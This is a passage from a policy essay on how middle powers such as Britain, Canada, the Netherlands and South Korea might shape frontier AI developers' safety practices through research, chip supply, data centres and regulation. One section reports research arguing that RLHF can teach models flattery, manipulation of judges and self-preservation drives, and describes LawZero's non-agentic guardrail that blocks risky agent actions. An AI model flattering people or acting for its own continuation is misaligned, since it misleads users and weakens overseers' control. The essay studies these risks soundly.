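Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, is probably the best-documented case of a safety method spreading from a middle power. It grew out of earlier research, but the version developers adopted owes most to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper with six authors. Three of them, including Jan Leike and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind, and two, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI in San Francisco.

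They wanted to train an AI system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a good backflip. Their method works as follows:

1. The system tries various actions, and a person watches two short clips of the results.
2. The person picks the better clip.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The system practises getting high scores, while people compare new clips to keep the reward model accurate.

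If the reward model gives clips A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour.

By 2022 Leike had moved to OpenAI and was a senior author of a paper that applied the method to language models. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, and other developers adopted it.

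This changed developers' practices far more than any AISI test has, but it is weak evidence of British leverage. The British government didn't have to persuade anyone to use the method. Google already owned DeepMind, OpenAI's researchers had helped to invent the method, and companies wanted it because it made their models more useful.

Some researchers in Montreal now think RLHF contributes to misalignment. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating human writing may already teach a model human drives, such as self-preservation. They argue that RLHF then adds pressure to steer people instead of informing them, because it rewards the model for how its answers affect the people judging them. They mention flattery as a present-day example of misalignment.

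### Montreal's AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, Montreal's AI institute, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. He has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, which grew out of Mila. It started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by the time the Gates Foundation announced a grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The Canadian and German money is about six times what LawZero had raised by then.

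Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes a February 2026 declaration in which the two countries named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and work with two Canadian data centre companies on compute. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government and market pressure. Its insulation from government will be harder to maintain now that two governments are its main backers, although they have less reason than investors to want a product quickly.

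LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what will happen without wanting anything to happen. Bengio and colleagues divide it into three stages:

1. **Label the evidence.** Suppose a web page describes a chemical as harmless. The system records that someone made this claim, with the source and date. It doesn't record the claim itself as a fact. It treats direct measurements and proven statements as facts.
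2. **Predict.** A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the labelled evidence. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, somewhat like the steps of a proof, which the Predictor then evaluates.
3. **Check before acting.** Ordinary code decides what to do with a prediction. If the Predictor expects an answer or action to make harm much more likely, the code blocks it.

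Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor's training "consequence-invariant" because it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Similarly, a weather forecaster paid for accuracy on past records gains nothing by exaggerating the chance of rain, as one whose pay depended on umbrella sales might learn to do.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Let p₁ be the Predictor's probability of harm if the agent goes ahead, and p₀ the probability if it does nothing. The guardrail blocks the action if

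ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit that the designers choose. Suppose α is 1, which means that the guardrail blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by more than about 2.7. (The numbers here are invented.)

| Situation | p₀ | p₁ | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky patch for a minor bug | 0.5% | 2% | 1.40 | Blocked |
| Same patch, but attackers may exploit the bug | 1.5% | 2% | 0.29 | Allowed |
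| Drastic patch during an attack | 30% | 50% | 0.85 | Allowed |

The second row shows why it helps to compare acting with doing nothing, because leaving a hole open can also be dangerous. The third row is more troubling because the guardrail allows an action that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of harm. A designer would probably want an absolute limit as well.

Bengio and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Roughly, they reason that a Predictor could cause these harms only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors do this by accident, and nothing in training favours those that do.

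The risk of disaster depends heavily on how rare coordinated misses are. Suppose a disaster requires the Predictor to miss 20 warnings, each with a one-in-ten chance of being missed. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is one in 10²⁰, but if they all stem from the same gap in the data, it could be one in ten. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes from missing data or too little compute, or misuse of an honest Predictor, and it doesn't stop someone from building the Predictor into an agent.

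Developers couldn't install Scientist AI today, because the paper sets out what the labelling stage must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. If LawZero builds one, developers would find Scientist AI easiest to adopt as a guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the original proposal from Mila, also suggested this use. Companies could test the guardrail alongside the monitoring models they already run. Replacing their agents with a system that has no goals would be a much bigger step, since agents are a large part of what they sell.

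A developer's safety document would be evidence of uptake if it reported which actions the Predictor had blocked and what other safeguards had missed. Until such a document appears, the Canadian and German commitment funds promising research that may influence frontier developers but has not been shown to do so.

### What Britain kept when Google bought DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million. British, American and EU regulators did not examine the purchase, according to *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, because DeepMind had valuable researchers but hardly any revenue, which put it below the thresholds for merger review. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) notes that the deal came up in the House of Lords only months after completion, in a general debate on research spending.

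Four years later the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale. He went on to chair the taskforce that became AISI, and the institute later hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at DeepMind. So London's talent helped Britain build a competent state laboratory, even though the country had lost control of its leading company.

DeepMind kept a good deal of independence for years, but that was Google's choice. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s decision to absorb DeepMind’s health division has sparked privacy fears* describes an early warning, Google's takeover of a DeepMind health app and the unit that made it. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share health data with its parent. In 2017, before the takeover, Britain's data protection regulator had found that a London hospital broke the law in handling patients' data for the app. British law constrained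 the hospital's use of data but couldn't keep DeepMind's health work separate from Google.

In August 2026 DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive. The new leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works from Mountain View, California. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to delayed models and a series of prominent departures. *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (ThePrint, 2026) argues that where a company's leaders work matters because they make big decisions there and other senior jobs tend to follow. But it concedes that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to sustain its research culture.

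Britain could now intervene in a sale like DeepMind's. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, passed after that sale, requires buyers of many AI companies to notify ministers, who can block a deal or attach conditions. Ministers might, for instance, require the buyer to give AISI early access to models. A government has much more bargaining power before a sale than after it, because the buyer needs its permission.

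Britain still has authority over how Google treats its British employees. In November 2026, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google let the Prospect union recruit in its British offices, including DeepMind's base at King's Cross (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). That authority may help employees who want to influence what Google does with AI.

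### Pressure from inside DeepMind

In February 2025 Alphabet removed from its ethics guidelines a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that some DeepMind staff responded by trying to form a union. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that more than 600 employees had petitioned against the deal.

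Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped working the day after Google announced the contract and formally resigned in October. Liguori then spoke publicly despite a clause that banned staff from disparaging the company for life. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving.

That looks like a success for employee pressure, and it could matter for safety, because former staff may be the first outsiders to know about a hidden danger. However, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the company had already changed new hires' contracts and described non-enforcement as its practice. Employees wanted the old contracts changed too. A written change would protect them better than an executive's assurance, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports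 that the company is considering one.

The assurance is arguably a small level 3 result on the influence scale, since it changes a practice that affects disclosure. Most of the credit belongs to Liguori and other staff. Google has kept the military contracts they were protesting.

The unions may get further. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to order a ballot, and Google would have to respect the result. Bot Mutiny estimates that about 1,000 staff are eligible, while Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. The organisers want a right to refuse certain work on ethical grounds, including technology that would let armies automate killing. Google's lawyers argue that staff can bargain only over holiday pay and hours. British law partly supports them, because recognition through the committee normally covers only pay, hours and holidays,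 and anything further needs the employer's agreement.

A union with a narrow legal mandate can still be powerful if its members are hard to replace. Employees told Steinhorn that departures are a major worry for DeepMind and that it hasn't laid anyone off in years. A strike could make the company's loss, D in the bargaining model, large. But Google can move sensitive work to California, and the change of leadership may make that easier. Some employees want to organise now, before companies claim that AI can replace researchers.

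Even a strong union might not press for better safety testing. Biddle (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori left over military work, unlike the researchers who have quit for fear that AI might turn against humanity. Staff who agree that Google should refuse a military contract may disagree about whether it should delay a model. A British government that values its alliance with Washington may not welcome demands that Google refuse military contracts.

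### Paris and its national developer

Facebook opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and DeepMind followed in 2018, the year France announced €1.5 billion of public money for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since chosen to open offices there. Talent can also leave foreign laboratories for local startups, as when three researchers from DeepMind and Meta, Facebook's parent, founded Mistral AI in Paris.

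France has more authority over Mistral than Britain has over DeepMind, because Mistral's headquarters and leadership are in Paris. But Mistral appears to be below the frontier threshold, so stricter rules for it would not directly change what the leading developers do. France could still help Mistral show that a demanding safety practice is affordable.

Mistral hasn't been an obvious example of this. When it released its first model in September 2023, it said the model had no moderation mechanism and invited others to help develop guardrails. The weights were public, so users could have removed any safeguard trained into them anyway. In November 2024 Mistral released a moderation service that sorts text into nine categories, including self-harm and dangerous or criminal content. Customers can use it to filter a model's inputs and outputs. The service is useful, but it doesn't measure whether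 the model has dangerous abilities.

A national developer can also change what its government wants. In late 2023, while Mistral was lobbying for lighter rules, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU requirements for general-purpose models such as Mistral's. A government that hopes its own company will catch up has a reason to keep the cost of safety requirements low for all developers.

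### Training staff for American companies

One objection to a talent strategy is that taxpayers pay to train researchers who then go to American companies. A frontier developer can offer more money and far more compute than a university, and the compute may matter more to researchers whose best ideas need thousands of chips. If these researchers then work on making models more capable, the hub may speed up the development that worries its government.

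Supporters can reply that researchers take their norms with them, as Leike's career illustrates. Leike earned a doctorate in Australia, worked at Oxford and DeepMind, and then helped OpenAI apply RLHF to language models. In May 2024 Leike resigned from OpenAI, saying publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and joined Anthropic. Leike had spent years in middle powers and clearly carried both a method and strong views into two frontier developers. But although the method spread widely, OpenAI's priorities apparently did not change enough to make Leike stay.

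Other cases are less encouraging. After running DeepMind for more than fourteen years, Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining why Google was dropping its weapons pledge. Mistral's founders had worked in large laboratories with safety researchers, but they released their first model without moderation. Working in a particular hub evidently doesn't determine how someone will behave under different commercial or political pressure.

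Careers like these are weak evidence either way, because people who already care about safety tend to choose jobs where they can work on it. A better test would compare researchers with similar jobs and interests who trained in different places, and look at what they did when safety concerns conflicted with a product launch. Few companies would let outsiders collect such data. Leaked memos and public resignations offer some evidence, but they overrepresent disputes that researchers lost.

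Instead of relying on norms, a government can pay for work that remains useful wherever the researchers go, such as published methods and open-source tools, and it can hire people back. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recommends that Britain invest in AI capability it can afford, especially the talent pipeline, and avoid competing head-to-head with the United States and China. A researcher who joins AISI after five years at a frontier developer brings back knowledge of how the company really works, which the British government would struggle to get any other way.

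## Chip equipment, memory chips and data centre sites

Countries that supply chipmaking equipment and memory, or that host data centres, seem to have firmer leverage over frontier developers than countries that train researchers. Factories and power stations are much harder to move than researchers, who can leave for an American employer. The best evidence on whether these countries do have firmer leverage is the Netherlands' two-year negotiation with Washington over which machines ASML could sell to China.

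### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Factories make AI chips by printing circuits onto discs of silicon, called wafers, one layer at a time.

1. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. Japanese companies lead in making it.
2. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects light off one, onto the wafer. The light hardens or softens the photoresist it hits. ASML makes the most advanced of these machines.
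3. The factory washes away the soft photoresist, etches the uncovered surface with a corrosive chemical, strips off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer.
4. A packaging plant mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory chips that feed it data. Most HBM comes from South Korean companies.

Printing smaller circuits requires light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). According to Dylan, they can make the chip generations that the industry labels 40nm down to 7nm. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres to make generations labelled 5nm and below. To produce this light, a laser fires at tin droplets 50,000 times a second and heats them to 220,000°C. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine steers it through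 a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes. A factory can make smaller circuits with a DUV machine by printing the same layer several times, but ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that this takes longer, costs more and causes more defects.

Memory matters because a processor needs data to reach it quickly. As CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains, a model's weights and working data sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while it runs. How quickly they reach the processor largely determines how big the model can be, how fast it answers and how many requests it can handle at once.

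| Input | Main suppliers | Market position | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Probably a decade or more |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | ASML dominant | Nikon is an alternative, but a much smaller one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% in the second quarter of 2026 | Orders can move between suppliers within a year; new factories take several |
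| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Dominant together | Probably years for the most advanced grades |

The replacement times are rough judgements. The best guide for EUV is its history. ASML began investing in the technology in the mid-1990s, and chipmakers did not use it in volume production until about 2019. A newcomer would have the advantage of knowing that EUV works, but would still need mirrors like Zeiss's and engineers with skills that people learn only on the machines. Canon has spent years on a method that stamps circuits onto the wafer instead, but its stamps still wear out too quickly. According to a Reuters report that ORF Middle East cites, China had built an EUV prototype by December 2025, but it was not yet commercially viable.

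Memory suppliers can displace each other much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), the source of the HBM figures, shows Samsung's share rising from 15% to 33% in a single year, while SK Hynix's fell from 64% to 50%. The share of Micron, the only American supplier, fell from 21% to 18%. A customer unhappy with one of the two Korean companies would therefore probably switch to the other.

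### The US-Dutch talks of 2022 to 2024

The Netherlands had kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. The United States then wanted it to restrict the more advanced DUV machines too. These were a large business for ASML, and Dylan concludes from interviews with former Dutch and American officials that the Dutch government would not have restricted them when it did without American pressure.

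| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China and urges allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises ASML with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte; later that month the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Hague requires export licences for ASML's most precise DUV immersion machines |
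| October 2023 | Washington claims authority over less precise ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| January 2024 | The Hague revokes licences for two of the most precise models |
| September 2024 | The Hague introduces its own licences for the less precise machines, so the American claim lapses |
| December 2024 | Washington restricts the re-export of ASML machines from third countries |

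("Precise" here refers to how accurately a machine lines up a new layer with the one below. The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered machines with an error of at most 1.5 nanometres, and the later rules went up to 2.4.)

The Dutch seemed to benefit from this in several ways. Washington restricted its own companies first, at some cost to equipment makers such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, called the move "a down payment" to allies who wanted to see America take a loss too. The restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. But Dylan argues that Washington would not have imposed these controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. If so, Washington's concession to the Dutch was something it wanted to do anyway.

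The Dutch also got a delay, since ASML had licences to ship restricted machines until January 2024, a year after the deal. It reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of its DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. Dylan replies that the two governments had settled the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch government revoked licences soon after American officials noticed how much ASML was shipping. The point about revoked licences is strong, but the one about the timetable is weaker because the Dutch could have bargained for the delay.

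The American rule of October 2023 let the Dutch government tell China that the United States had forced it to act. This was convenient for the Dutch, but the United States gave up nothing by providing the excuse.

Several former American officials regretted not pushing harder. They had a stronger legal tool from the beginning, which one called a "pistol on the table". They didn't use it mainly because Biden had promised to repair America's alliances. They also worried that foreign companies would respond by redesigning their products to avoid American parts. None of them mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation.

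The worry about American parts is a kind of Dutch leverage. It came from what ASML might gradually do to protect its business, without any threat from the Dutch government. In the bargaining model, it is believable because the company would gain by doing it. But this leverage works over many years and only discourages Washington from overusing one legal tool, so it would not get an AI model tested.

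The talks also showed that a government may not fully control its own chokepoint. The volume of ASML's sales to China surprised Dutch officials, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive in November 2023. A carefully measured threat, such as delaying a few customers' orders by a few weeks, would need much closer coordination between the government and the company.

### American law in a Dutch factory

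The "pistol" was the foreign direct product rule. Most export controls apply to goods leaving the country that imposes them. This rule lets the US Commerce Department control goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. Suppose ASML built a machine in the Netherlands entirely from European parts, except for a control chip designed with American software. Commerce could write the rule so that ASML needed an American licence to sell that machine to a factory in Shanghai.

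The October 2023 measure used a related test, based on a product's American content. American law does not normally cover foreign goods that contain only a small proportion of controlled American parts. Commerce set that allowance at zero for certain lithography machines, so a single controlled part brought a machine under American law.

ASML could not easily escape either test. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which funded some of the early research. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another subsidiary makes inspection tools in San Jose, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. (Congress cut the department's EUV budget in 1996, Intel organised a consortium to continue the work, and ASML joined. It then bought the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. So ASML owes its monopoly partly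 to American research.)

If the Dutch government nevertheless stopped deliveries of EUV machines, the main early effect would be slower growth in chip production, since ASML makes about 70 a year and the machines that chipmakers already own would keep running. Withdrawing the engineers who maintain those machines would probably hurt chipmakers sooner. The Netherlands would suffer too, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The US government could then cut off ASML's supply of light sources. Dylan describes the likely result as mutually assured destruction "at best", before counting any American response in finance or defence. One interviewee found it hard to see the Dutch winning such an exchange.

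This is only one case, and Dylan does not say how many officials gave interviews. The Americans among them had served an administration that was unusually keen on allies, and they were explaining their decisions afterwards. Officials may also be reluctant to admit that a small ally frightened them. More importantly, the Dutch government never made a clear threat, so the case mostly shows that owning a chokepoint does not by itself make others nervous. An explicit threat might have had more effect.

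It was also a dispute about China, in which the Dutch wanted to be left alone. On AI safety they would be making a demand, which I think would be harder. In 2023 they were protected mainly by American goodwill towards allies, which they could easily lose by threatening to withhold machines.

### A second dispute over ASML

A dispute over the MATCH Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in April 2026, may soon provide a better test. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. A company that disobeyed could lose American parts, software or customers (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*,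 2026).

The Dutch response was mild at first. In May the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected in written answers to parliament that each country is responsible for its own export rules (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). He said the government had taken its objections to Congress and the administration, and did not mention withholding anything. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. The Dutch government expects membership to bring jobs, finance and economic security (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026).

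By November the language was tougher. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma (2026)) relays a Reuters report that if the bill became law, the Dutch government would ask the US government not to enforce it and would work with the EU on a response, including possible countermeasures. The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill in December. If they weakened it because they feared countermeasures, that would be evidence against Dylan's conclusion.

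The Dutch now have less to lose in China. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from roughly 30% in 2025, and Quell reports that demand for AI chips brought ASML record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. These changes may make it easier for the Dutch to accept American controls, but they don't reduce ASML's dependence on American parts.

In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and CSIS describes supply disruptions that shut Honda factories in Mexico. A middle power in the chip supply chain can therefore face pressure from both the United States and China.

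Dutch law probably wouldn't let the government use ASML for AI safety. Sjoerdsma's answers describe a system, based on an EU regulation, in which officials judge each export application on its merits to protect national security and keep technology from dangerous users. On those grounds they could refuse a machine to a factory that supplies an army, but it would be much harder to justify refusing one to TSMC in Taiwan because an American developer had skipped a safety test.

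### South Korea's memory chips

South Korea looks stronger than the Netherlands in one respect, because every new AI processor needs memory and production would suffer as soon as stocks ran low if deliveries stopped. SK Hynix and Samsung supply about 83% of high-bandwidth memory, and Micron couldn't replace them soon. Data centres were on course to take 70% of all memory chips in 2026, and CSIS reports that the memory shortage is generally expected to last well into the 2030s.

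A long embargo would still be ruinous. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three companies will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income between 2026 and 2028 from DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM. The two Korean companies have 63% of that market, according to Counterpoint. If profits follow market share, stopping all their DRAM sales would cost them about $30 billion a month.

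By contrast, South Korea's own loss from a short delay during a shortage (M in the bargaining model) might be very small, because buyers would still want the chips a few weeks later and might pay more for them.

But retaliation could be severe. South Korea depends on American troops for its defence, and its memory factories use American equipment, which exposes them to the foreign direct product rule. CSIS adds that SK Hynix and Samsung have needed one-year waivers to bring foreign DUV machines into their factories in China. Washington could hurt them by declining to renew a waiver, without announcing any new sanction. Of Dylan's three conditions, South Korea comes close to meeting the one about substitutes, but it would struggle to withstand escalation.

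South Korea's behaviour so far suggests that it sees memory mainly as a way to attract investment. In October 2025, Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate* describes plans to reach 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. According to Sun (2025), SK noted that this was more than double the industry's total capacity for high-bandwidth memory. The presidential adviser Kim Yong-beom told reporters that much of Stargate "would be impossible without memory chips from the two companies".

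That is a clear description of a chokepoint, yet Kim also said that South Korea was open to helping finance Stargate, as The Express Tribune (2025) reports. The president's office emphasised the benefits of an early foothold for Korean chipmakers and data centres on Korean soil. South Korea's safety institute was almost a year old by then, so the government had somewhere to send a model if it had asked for one.

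### Where a safety condition could go

Two other companies usually sit between a memory maker and a frontier developer. SK Hynix sells HBM to a chip designer such as Nvidia, the largest buyer. Nvidia sells finished processors to a cloud company, which rents computing capacity to the developer. Any of these transactions could include a condition.

| Agreement | What it might require | Main difficulty |
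|---|---|---|
| Korean export licence | Memory goes only to buyers who promise that end users will meet safety rules | Export law is mostly about who receives a product, not how a distant developer tests its models |
| Memory maker and chip designer | The designer passes the condition on to its customers | Nvidia would have to police cloud companies that can also design their own chips |
| Cloud company and developer | The developer shows test results before renting capacity for a large training run | Some cloud companies own stakes in the developers they would have to refuse |
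| Memory maker, or its government, and developer | The developer gives South Korea's institute early access to new models | It affects only developers who deal with Korea directly |

TechInsights finds that large buyers increasingly sign long-term contracts to secure memory supplies, and a buyer worried about shortages might accept an unusual clause in return for priority. But the clause would have to be carried through two more contracts to reach the developer. If each company in between had a 60% chance (an invented figure) of passing it on and enforcing it, the clause would bind the developer only 36% of the time.

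Memory chip makers have direct links to two frontier AI developers, Google and OpenAI. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business and owns Google DeepMind, so a memory supplier that contracts with Google is dealing with the company that decides when to release Gemini. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) finds that Google's demand for HBM is growing fastest. OpenAI dealt directly with Samsung and SK and signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry on possible data centres.

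That memorandum seems to me the most promising place for a safety condition, because a government is already a party to it. South Korea could ask for four weeks of access to each new frontier model before release. The burden on OpenAI would be modest, since it already gives AISI similar access. The US government might object, as it did to early British testing in September 2026.

A condition in a memory contract would also have to cover both Korean companies. If only SK Hynix insisted on one, Samsung would take the order, and its recent gains show how fast orders can shift. The South Korean government would have to coordinate two rivals that would probably both rather use the shortage to raise prices.

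Japan's materials have a similar attraction. Factories use up photoresist and have to keep buying it, so they would feel a cut-off sooner than a halt in machine deliveries. But Japanese photoresist goes to chip factories, so it is even further from the developer than Korean memory is, and customers have already learned from Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea to look for other suppliers.

### Trading a site for access

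Countries that don't make a specialised machine or chip can offer land, electricity or money. The United Arab Emirates, the leading example, became the first foreign partner in Stargate. Chatham House describes it as using its capital, energy and geopolitical position to gain access to advanced American models and a place in the American data centre system.

The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the UAE signed in June 2026, gives an idea of the terms of such partnerships. It came out of a Pax Silica meeting in Washington, and 35 countries signed it, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bahrain and Qatar were also signatories (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). In the full text, which is just over a page long, the signatories state that they intend to support investment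 in data centres, wider access to compute, energy projects and "a pro-growth regulatory environment" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*).

The statement expresses hope for "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", but it places no safety duty on developers and includes no request for anyone to test a model, report an incident or delay a release. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments should not see AI primarily "through the lens of restriction". A host that signed the statement and then demanded safety tests would at least have to explain the apparent conflict.

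The statement is not a contract, and the agreements for a particular data centre may say more. Still, the alliance's founding text has the same gap. The Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025, reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), calls trustworthy systems "essential" but does not define them or require anything of the companies that build them.

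It isn't clear that partners can count on access either. The declaration's signatories promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Six months later, Washington barred all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the ban was still in force when the Netherlands joined on 24 June.

These texts, Dylan's account of the Dutch talks and Sjoerdsma's answers to parliament contain no demand by a supplier or host that a frontier developer adopt a safety practice. A supplier or host may have made one privately, since the US-Dutch deal of January 2023 was also unpublished. On the public evidence, though, chip suppliers and hosts have not used what they control to reach even level 1 of the influence scale.

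This may be because hardly anyone has advised them to try. Chatham House suggests that countries aligning with a superpower negotiate access guarantees, rules on data and conditions for either side to suspend the arrangement. The policy writer Leicht wants middle powers to find bottlenecks in AI-driven growth and trade them for compute, models and protection. Leicht advises doing this as early as possible, arguing that the terms will get worse.

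A host that did want a safety term would do better to put a modest one in the original contract than to add it later. Before construction, the developer can usually build somewhere else, so a demanding host may lose the project. Once the building is full of expensive chips, the host has more leverage, because it controls the electricity and the developer can't leave quickly. But a government that rewrites the terms at that point will find it hard to attract the next investor, and it still needs American permission to replace the chips when they become obsolete.

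The condition would also have to suit the size of the site. The two data centres that OpenAI planned with Samsung and SK in South Korea were to start at 20 megawatts, according to The Express Tribune. That is enough for perhaps 10,000 leading AI chips, while the largest clusters have hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would not change how it trains its best model to keep a site that small, but it might well agree to tell the South Korean government about serious incidents involving models that run there, and to let the country's institute test those models on site.

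## National and European rules on foreign developers

A government can place duties on OpenAI without owning a data centre, because it can make rules for any company that wants customers in its country. A developer that ignores those rules risks a fine or losing access to that market.

Such rules can also affect people elsewhere. A developer that has changed a model for one large market may find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere than to maintain two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the city where European Union officials draft rules for about 450 million consumers.

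### When a local rule spreads

Whether a rule spreads depends on the cost of treating markets differently. Suppose that following a European rule worldwide would cost a developer an extra $20 million, while a separate European version would cost $50 million. The developer would follow the rule everywhere. If the separate version cost $5 million, it would probably limit the change to Europe. (These figures are invented.)

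Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over which of these cases AI resembles. Christoph (2026) compares AI rules with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, write fuller risk assessments only for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would be expensive.

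Both could be right, because they have different duties in mind.

| Duty | Can a developer limit it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second model |
| Protect the model's weights from thieves | No, because thieves need only one copy |
| Filter prompts and answers | Yes, country by country |
| Send a regulator a risk report | Yes |
| Finish certain tests before release | Partly, by launching elsewhere first |

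Safety tests required in one jurisdiction can benefit users in others, even if those jurisdictions don't require the tests. If tests for European regulators exposed a serious flaw, the developer would find it hard to justify fixing it only for Europeans.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues looked for such duties in twenty jurisdictions in June and July 2026. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, and did not accept news reports or summaries as sources. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each document dealt with general-purpose AI or with risks specific to it. The 101 documents that passed ranged from statutes to national strategies. The researchers then extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting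 serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

A comparison of twenty jurisdictions found that governments mostly agree on which subjects to cover but not on how binding the rules should be. Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three of the four subjects, yet only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The EU alone has binding rules on all four. Japan and Kenya also cover all four, but without any binding law.

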